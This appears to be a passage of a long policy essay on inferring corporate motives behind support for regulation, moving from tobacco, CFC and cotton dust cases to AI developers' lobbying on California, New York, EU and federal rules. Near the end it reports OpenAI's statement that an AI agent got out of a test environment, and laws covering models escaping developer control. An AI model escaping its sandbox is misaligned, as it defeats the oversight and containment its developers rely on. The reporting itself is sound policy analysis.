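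The strongest evidence that a firm acted from responsibility rather than another motive is its support for clauses that hurt it, such as audits, penalties or the loss of an exemption. The clause has to hurt the firm at least as much as its competitors, or the firm may support it to gain an advantage over them. Opposition to such a clause is weaker evidence of other motives, since a well-meaning firm may think the clause is badly drafted.

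A firm that supports a rule defensively has a reason to work quietly to weaken it while praising it in public. A firm seeking an advantage wants the rule in private too, so its internal reasons for supporting the rule are better evidence of its motive than the support itself.

A defensive firm's support for regulation should fade once the threat of a stricter law recedes. A responsible firm should keep asking for it while the harm continues, and a firm with an advantage should keep asking while the rule still burdens its competitors.

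Two of these tests together can be much more informative than one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the three motives are equally likely to be a firm's main one, and the firm then keeps supporting a rule after the threat has passed. Suppose also that 80 percent of responsible firms would do this, 70 percent of firms seeking an advantage and 20 percent of defensive ones. Dividing each figure by their total of 170 gives probabilities of 47, 41 and 12 percent. Defence now looks unlikely, but the other two motives are almost level. The firm might also back a clause that hurts it more than its competitors, which perhaps half of responsible firms would do but only a tenth of the others. The probabilities then become 82, 14 and 4 percent. This calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, which they may not be.

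The table applies the tests to the earlier cases.

| | Timing | Who pays most | Clauses that hurt the firm | Private and public positions | After a threat eased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | US rules looked likely | Customers and small producers | Fought early HCFC bans | Broadly consistent in 1986 | Cut research around 1980 |
| Philip Morris | Thought regulation inevitable | Perhaps rivals needing advertising | Dropped demand for legal protection | Stressed image in private | Kept lobbying for a law |
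| Pesticide makers | After patents expired | Generic manufacturers | Sought limits on old products | Not known | No clear threat |
| Mattel | After its recalls | Small toymakers | Won in-house testing | Not known | Not known |
| Oil producers | As methane rules returned | Owners of low-producing wells | Sought weaker requirements | Often inconsistent | Backed a weaker rule |
| DNA synthesis firms | Before any binding law | Suppliers that do not screen | Backed audits and penalties | Not known | Not yet tested |

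The pesticide makers show why no single column of the table is enough to tell the motives apart. When they asked for limits on their own products, generic manufacturers were the ones still selling them, so the request was less of a sacrifice than it appears. The DNA companies' row most favours the responsibility view, but two of its cells are empty.

Missing evidence also makes the comparison between Philip Morris and Mattel unfair. We know about Philip Morris's private plans because lawsuits exposed them. One was Project Sunrise, which Glantz and colleagues describe as an 11-year plan to restore the company's reputation. It began in 1996, the year the FDA issued the rule that Philip Morris sued to block. Mattel's files may or may not contain something similar.

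Even experts in the same business can struggle to identify a competitor's motive. Maxwell and Briscoe report that when DuPont publicly supported limits on CFCs in 1986, European producers feared it had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes.

### Measuring gains and losses with share prices

Economists have tried to estimate who pays for a rule, and how much, through event studies, which measure how share prices move on news of the rule. A share's price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so the news should move it by roughly what they think the rule will cost the company or bring in.

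The economist first predicts what the share's return would have been without the news, usually from how it has moved with the market in the past. Suppose a textile company's shares have typically gained 0.02 percent a day plus 1.2 times the market's gain. If the market rises 0.5 percent on the day of the news, the predicted return is 0.02 + 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.62 percent.

The "abnormal return" is the actual return minus the predicted return. If the predicted return was 0.62 percent and the shares fell 2.38 percent, the abnormal return is −3 percent, or a loss of $15 million for a company worth $500 million.

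The last step is to check whether the gap could be due to chance, since share prices move every day for reasons nobody can identify. If the company's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, a gap of 3 percent or more in either direction will occur by chance on about one day in 20. Economists usually call a gap rarer than that statistically significant.

A longer period makes the test less precise. Random movements grow with the square root of the number of days, so a standard deviation of 1.5 percent for one day becomes about 4.7 percent over ten days and nearly 24 percent over a year of 250 trading days.

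#### The cotton dust dispute

Breathing cotton dust can cause byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration tightened its limits on dust in textile plants. The industry's trade association, the American Textile Manufacturers Institute, fought the standard to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in June 1981. The industry had not asked for the rule, but economists used it to test whether a costly rule can enrich the firms that have to obey it.

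Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that regulation can increase a firm's profits if prices rise by more than the firm's own costs. According to *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995), Maloney and McCormick's evidence came from the monthly stock returns of 14 textile firms over a 12-month period around 1980, when the cotton dust standard took effect. Both cotton firms and makers of man-made fibres had positive abnormal returns.

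Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) reached a different result in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, using daily returns and 17 events in the standard's history. No single event had a statistically significant effect on textile share prices. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the industry either to lose or to be no worse off. The best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, and larger firms had no advantage over smaller ones.

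The two studies differ mostly in the length of the period they treated as the event. A 12-month period includes the effect of news that leaked out gradually, but also the effects of everything else that happened to textile companies that year, such as changes in demand or foreign competition. Averaging over 14 firms does not remove these influences, because they affect all the firms at once. Using daily returns around particular dates avoids most of this problem, but leaves out earlier price changes that occurred because investors had already guessed the news.

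The gains at man-made fibre firms could mean that the standard pushed up textile prices generally, or that 1980 was a good year for textile shares for some unrelated reason. Hughes and colleagues' design is better at excluding unrelated news, and their result fits the industry's decision to sue. But their estimate of 23 percent is imprecise, since the combined evidence was also compatible with no effect. The dispute leaves little support for the claim that investors expected the standard to enrich large cotton firms. Bartel and Thomas had cited that claim in *Predation through Regulation* (1985) as something economists had already shown.

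The later effects on the mills are a separate matter. OSHA's consultants had forecast capital costs of $550 million, but a 1983 study estimated the actual cost at $245 million, according to Public Citizen's *five rules that save workers lives*. Mills complied largely by installing modern machinery, which also raised productivity. Feroz and colleagues examined company accounts from 1974 to 1991 and found that surviving textile and clothing firms used their resources more efficiently after the standard took effect. Large firms did better than small ones.

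These findings can be true even if investors were right to expect a loss, since a company may become more efficient after an investment it would rather not have made. It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to the standard. Imports rose and the number of firms fell throughout the period, so mills had other strong reasons to modernise.

#### Share prices and the 2009 climate bill

Kennard also ran an event study on the House bill to cap carbon emissions, covering all listed American manufacturers. She compared their returns with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a share index, using the 25 days before the vote and the ten days after it. She excluded the last five days before the vote from the earlier period, in case investors had anticipated the result.

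The abnormal returns were negative on average, as expected for a bill that would have raised energy costs. The average firm lost value in nearly every industry, but in many industries a minority of firms gained. This supports Kennard's claim that the bill would have affected competitors in the same industry very differently.

The House passed the bill by only 219 votes to 212, so the result probably surprised some investors. But random movements would make some shares rise even if the bill hurt every firm equally, and the Senate had yet to vote. The study is therefore better evidence of the average loss than of any particular firm's gain. Kennard tested lobbying separately, using the coal measures described earlier, so her share-price results do not show that the firms whose shares rose were the ones that supported the bill.

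### What share prices cannot show

Investors often expect a rule before it passes, which hides much of its effect on share prices. If they already think a rule costing a company $100 million is 80 percent likely to pass, its passage lowers the company's value by only $20 million. For a company worth $1 billion, that is 2 percent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined 20 major changes in US regulation since 1887 and found that stock-price tests had surprisingly little power to detect any effect. Investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements.

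Investors can also be wrong. *Anticipated versus Realized Benefits* found that an event study of a change in US trade law poorly predicted the benefits that individual firms later received.

Bartel and Thomas argue that unionised workers may take part of a firm's windfall as higher wages, so a study of profits alone could badly understate the windfall. Share prices are also of little use when the product is a small part of the company's business, as CFCs were for DuPont.

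A rise in the share price does not even show whether a firm wanted an advantage over competitors or protection from a stricter rule. The firm that backed a $120 million rule to escape the threat of a $500 million one was $80 million better off on average, so its value would rise by that amount when the moderate rule passed, even though the rule costs it money and hurts no competitor.

Competitors' share prices can help distinguish these motives. Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* explains how economists use them to judge mergers. Rivals' shares should rise if a merger will lead to higher prices and fall if it will create a more efficient company. Similarly, a rule that helps one firm by burdening its competitors should lower their shares, while a moderate rule that removes a threat to the whole industry should raise them. This test can't be used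 when the competitors are small private companies with no share price, as many textile mills and toymakers are.

None of this shows what managers wanted. They may have expected a different result than investors did, or expected a profit without being motivated by it. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in *Cotton dust regulation* that large textile firms had a vested interest in keeping the standard once they had paid to meet it. A study of their interests at that point would have misrepresented why the industry behaved as it did in 1978.

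### Does the motive matter if the rule works?

Maxwell and Briscoe see the CFC treaty as an encouraging example for environmental groups, which could find allies inside the industry because some producers stood to gain more than others. The two writers call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and think more attention should go to ways of getting firms likely to gain from environmental measures to support them.

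A firm that supports regulation of its own product can help campaigners in ways it did not intend. Campaigners against CFCs gained a powerful supporter in DuPont, and once the industry had admitted that it could develop substitutes, they had a far stronger case for ending production much sooner than DuPont wanted.

On this argument, asking about motives is a distraction, because the Montreal Protocol protects people from skin cancer whether DuPont supported it out of concern or for profit. *Rent Seeking Behind the Green Curtain* (Adler 1996) quotes Robert McCormick, one of the economists who studied cotton dust, as saying that when people invoke the public interest to support regulation, "there is always a private interest lurking in the background". McCormick meant this as a warning, but if every rule has a private interest behind it, finding that interest doesn't help us identify the bad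 rules.

Critics of these coalitions answer that a firm's motives shape a rule's exemptions, deadlines and enforcement, which can determine whether the rule works. Their best example is the scrubber requirement for new power plants, which protected eastern coal producers from competition with cleaner western coal. In 1977 those producers and the miners' union also won a clause that let officials order plants to burn local coal if buying it elsewhere would put local miners out of work. The Senate kept the clause by 45 votes to 44.

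Adler reports that the higher cost of new plants kept older, dirtier ones running, and that sulphur dioxide emissions rose in some regions. He worked for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and was looking for examples of environmental rules that had gone wrong. This example is still hard to dismiss, because someone who wanted only clean air would have had no reason to care where the coal came from.

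The 2009 tobacco law also contains clauses that are easier to explain by commercial interests than by health. It banned free samples of smokeless tobacco at football and baseball games but allowed them at rodeos and stock car races. It also requires the FDA, when setting the date a new product standard takes effect, to minimise economic loss and disruption to trade as far as public health permits. Glantz and colleagues note that the agency could later tighten the rule on samples. The clause on dates is more serious because it gives manufacturers an argument for delay whenever the FDA sets a new standard.

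Enforcement can be uneven too. Bartel and Thomas studied profits and wages in US manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They concluded that workplace and environmental rules transferred wealth from small, non-union firms in the South and West to large, unionised firms in the Northeast and Midwest. One reason was that OSHA enforced its rules more intensively, per worker, against small and non-union firms. The study does not show that large firms arranged this. It relied on industry averages and used safety penalties as a stand-in for the cost of complying with OSHA's rules. Bartel and Thomas also acknowledged that they did not test whether the rules' benefits outweighed their costs.

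The critics are right that details matter, but anyone can object to a bad clause without knowing why a firm wanted it. Knowing the motive helps most while legislators are still negotiating a bill. The tobacco law, for instance, prohibits claims that could lead consumers to think the FDA endorses a tobacco product or that regulation has made it less harmful. In his letter endorsing the bill, the chief executive of Philip Morris's parent company said that some provisions might restrict truthful communication. Glantz and colleagues suspect he meant this prohibition, in which case his objection was a good reason to keep it.

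### Questions that do not depend on motive

Researchers can assess whether a product does harm, whether a rule would reduce that harm and what the rule would cost without knowing why anyone supported the rule. Viscusi answered all three questions for cotton dust without asking who had wanted the standard. The standard improved workers' health as expected and cost much less than forecast, but he judged that it still cost far more than the results were worth and that more efficient ways of achieving similar results were available. Libecap (2025), in *Where's Coase?*, similarly concludes that three US environmental laws provide public goods but at a high cost. He thinks the pursuit of private gain through politics explains much of that cost, though a reader could accept his figures without accepting that explanation.

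Courts can often avoid the question of motive as well. In the early 1990s the EPA proposed to guarantee ethanol, a fuel made from corn, 30 percent of the market for certain petrol additives. Farm interests wanted the rule, while the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and the American Petroleum Institute opposed it. In April 1995 a federal appeals court struck it down. The judges did not have to decide the ethanol lobby's motives, because Congress had authorised the programme to reduce air pollution, and the EPA admitted that the ethanol requirement would not further reduce the pollutants concerned and might even make the air worse.

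Motive matters more for predicting what the firm itself will do. Campaigners need to know whether its support will last through the next election, and regulators need to know how far to trust studies that only the firm can see. Misjudging either can do serious damage, but legislators can limit it by requiring outside tests, writing deadlines into the law and publishing the data, so that less depends on the firm's goodwill.

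Governments can also act on a firm's interests, which are much easier to establish than its motives. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty commits governments to protecting their tobacco policy from the industry's influence. Its guidelines advise them to keep tobacco company employees off committees that set public health policy. A government that follows this advice will sometimes exclude a sincere and knowledgeable person, but it doesn't have to judge who is sincere. The United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it when Congress gave the industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's tobacco committee.

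## What AI developers have asked for and what they have opposed

Congress has not passed a law aimed specifically at the most capable AI models. The main binding rules come from California, New York and the European Union, and the companies that must obey them have lobbied on all three. The largest Western developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX). Their lobbying on actual bills has often conflicted with their general calls for regulation.

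### Licensing, from 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. He proposed that the agency be able to withdraw a licence if a company broke its safety standards, and that independent experts audit the models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing later that month. Google preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. No licensing law followed.

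Six days after the hearing, Altman and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The strictest rules they proposed would therefore have applied to systems nobody had built yet, not to the products OpenAI was selling.

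In 2022 the EU was negotiating its AI Act, whose draft put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023. Google also opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk, and Meta sought exemptions for models that anyone can download, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Microsoft lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models too. The final Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, gave these models separate, lighter duties.

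Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous". He asked for a single light federal framework to replace differing state laws. He had earlier requested a power similar to the one he now opposed, when he asked for a licence requirement for developing models. A development licence is not quite the same as release approval, but both let an agency stop a company from proceeding.

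### SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules.

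At a summit in Seoul that May, all six companies had similarly promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks within limits. But each company would set its own limits and judge whether it had met them. SB 1047 would have let a court review that judgement, which was much more than any of them had accepted voluntarily.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic said it would support the bill if state senator Scott Wiener amended it, and he made some of the changes the company wanted. In August 2024, Anthropic stopped short of endorsing the new version but told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning. Elon Musk wrote that California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because it covered only the largest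 models, and convened a group of experts to recommend an alternative.

### SB 53, the law that California adopted

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the first US state law written specifically for frontier developers. It mostly requires disclosure and doesn't prohibit any company from releasing a model.

The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company below the computing threshold has no duties under the law, whatever its revenue. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has a lighter set of duties than a large one.

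| What the law requires | Who must do it |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
| Refrain from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers | All frontier developers |
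| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large frontier developers |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from models used only inside the company | Large frontier developers |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a mass-casualty weapon, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. This is at most 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue.

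Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a few days before the final vote. Anthropic (2025) said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that Anthropic "already does" the required testing and disclosure.

SB 53 did add somewhat to Anthropic's obligations. A company that ignores the plan it publishes under the law may have to pay a penalty, rather than just face criticism as it would for breaking a voluntary promise. The law also made confidential reports on internal models and deadlines for reporting incidents compulsory. However, companies still largely decide how demanding their plans are, and they can weaken a plan later if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

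Shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill, legislators had also made it easier to accept by narrowing it to focus on large developers and removing a section that would eventually have required outside audits. Anthropic still warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. It also wanted companies to publish more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules.

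The other companies' positions on SB 53 were harder to read than their positions on SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave qualified approval | Endorsed it before the final vote |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California not to add its own requirements |
| Google | Opposed | A trade group representing it opposed the bill |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed |
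| Microsoft | No prominent position of its own | No prominent position of its own |
| xAI | Musk gave qualified support | No public position |

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, OpenAI wrote to Newsom urging the state to treat companies as complying with its rules if they had signed up to European or federal safety arrangements. The letter did not mention SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill. That listing is generous, because if Newsom had followed the letter's advice, OpenAI could have met the state's requirements through commitments it had already made elsewhere.

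TechNet, a trade group representing Google, argued that SB 53 was too broad and that its disclosures could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. The final law lets companies redact such information. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from before Newsom signed the bill, describes it as turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. If that description is right, the companies that opposed the bill were mostly opposing a legal requirement to keep their public commitments.

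### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, also criticised the bill, though Anthropic has supported other state legislation on AI safety.

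Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The amended law applies to large developers and uses SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and reduces the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of the result but said they would prefer a federal law.

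The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will then oversee companies. Those that already comply with California's SB 53 will mainly have to deal with this second regulator and report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must document how it built its model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of California's computing threshold, and the Act has no revenue threshold for these duties.

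The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to explain how companies could comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it has met its duties under the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet those duties up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

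OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's full code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show in other ways that it met the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The safety chapter is stricter than SB 53. Signatories must generally let independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless they can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They must also report some serious incidents within days. The companies that signed had therefore accepted outside evaluation in Europe shortly before California's legislators removed audits from SB 53. But signing is limited evidence that American firms would welcome the same rules at home, because the EU's AI Act would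 have bound them either way.

### Federal pre-emption

The companies have disagreed most openly about whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta called for federal pre-emption in 2025, arguing that differing state rules would slow innovation. Lobbyists for Microsoft also backed it. That May, the House voted to suspend most state AI regulation for ten years and put very little in its place, but the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1.

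Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three months later, it said a federal law would be better than a patchwork of state ones. The Future of Life Institute treats that statement as a departure from the company's earlier position, but the two are compatible, because a company can prefer a federal law and still want to keep state laws until there is one.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 continued to apply. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state regulation unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Congress had not passed a general pre-emption of state AI laws by early December 2026.

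### Liability for harm

None of these American laws gives injured people a new right to sue an AI company. Wiener stressed in his press release that SB 53 imposed no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. Victims can still sue under ordinary state law, for example for negligence.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers as they might sue the maker of a defective machine. Congress has not passed it. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. It would have protected only developers that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on their safety practices.

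Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while avoiding a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic objected that a transparency law should not excuse companies from responsibility. Both companies already published safety reports, so the bill would have given them substantial legal protection while requiring little new of them.

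### Money in elections

AI companies and their executives have also spent heavily on the American elections that decide who writes these laws, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest of these committees, started in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was a main backer, along with Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, and his wife. The committee campaigns for a single national framework and against stricter state laws. In November 2025 it chose as its first target Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. The Brockmans gave a further $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. These were personal donations, not donations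 by OpenAI.

By February 2026 Meta had committed about $65 million of its own money to several committees that support candidates friendly to the AI industry, mainly in state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes federal pre-emption without a strong federal standard. Google and Microsoft have long had committees that collect limited donations from employees and give to both parties. Musk has spent more on elections than any of the others, including over $250 million in 2024, but to support causes much broader than AI.

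These sums are difficult to compare because some are donations and others are plans, and the committees also advertise on subjects unrelated to AI. But they do show that Brockman and Meta supported groups that resist state regulation, while Anthropic supported one that defends it.

### Voluntary commitments to the White House

The Trump administration has mainly asked companies for voluntary commitments. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Goryachev reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) that officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed two years earlier to give a federal testing institute early access to their models.

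On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration in early December. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to convene an independent board committee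 to review compliance.

None of this is legally binding. The companies have promised to hire auditors by December, with no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its promise with a signed contract and no findings. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House has considered giving the accord legal force, which would matter more than any of the current deadlines.

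How much the accord adds depends on the company. Anthropic had already committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have long had teams that test their models for dangerous capabilities. For these three, the accord mainly adds the common deadlines and the board review. Nvidia, best known for making the chips that others use to train their models, may have more to set up.

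### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Amodei began to ask for more than transparency in the summer of 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that transparency laws and chip export controls had seemed to be all that was possible, but "are not enough". Anthropic published a policy framework the same month. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

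Politico then obtained a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress and published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess frontier developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

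The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also pre-empt some state AI laws.

The damage figures resemble those in SB 53, but the California law requires companies to assess and describe risks of that size, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to show a risk at least that large before it could stop a release. Under the reported wording, officials who thought a model might help someone build a weapon that could kill 500 people would have to let the company release the model if they could not show that an attack was imminent.

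AI safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill associated with Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and said it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The government already has some relevant powers, and has used an export control directive, for example, to suspend access to two of Anthropic's own models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A bill that lists the only grounds for blocking a model could plausibly limit such powers, but whether this draft would have done so depends on its exact wording.

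Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had drafted its published ideas as legislation because policymakers wanted to see them in that form. He said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that the company would change the bill.

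The draft has no legal force. If Congress had passed it, the evaluations would have added fairly little to what Anthropic was beginning to do voluntarily, but they could have added a good deal for other developers. The power to block a model would have been a new but narrow legal constraint on all of them, including Anthropic.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the end of November, went further and proposed legislation on five subjects: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and the pace of frontier development generally. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors without people in control. Amodei also said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training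 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that these steps included a delay to training. Amodei's proposal is an outline rather than a bill, so it is too early to compare it with the October draft clause by clause.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

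*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. OpenAI said only that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. The proposal therefore binds nobody, and it is not yet clear whether it would require OpenAI to change its plans. OpenAI also said that an AI agent had got out of a test environment in September, that the company had then paused work on its strongest models, and that the pause had hurt it competitively. It presented shared rules as a way to keep cautious companies from falling behind, which is the same argument as in the two-firm example.

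To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI suggested perplexity. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the idea a week earlier, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put it forward. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one, and perplexity measures how well they do this. If a model gave the correct pieces of a test text the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

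loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the text has two pieces, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.02. The loss is (0.69 + 3.91) / 2, or 2.30, and the perplexity is 10. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower loss and a lower perplexity.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this and considered perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. Perplexity is practical because it is a single number that companies already calculate.

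#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published loss figures for Anthropic's models and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of its training, reinforcement learning, when the developer rewards it for solving problems, writing working code and being helpful. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives a comparison of four older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5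 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objected that companies could easily evade the limit. A company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse without the model being any weaker. This is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme with no inspector, because each company would report its own loss.

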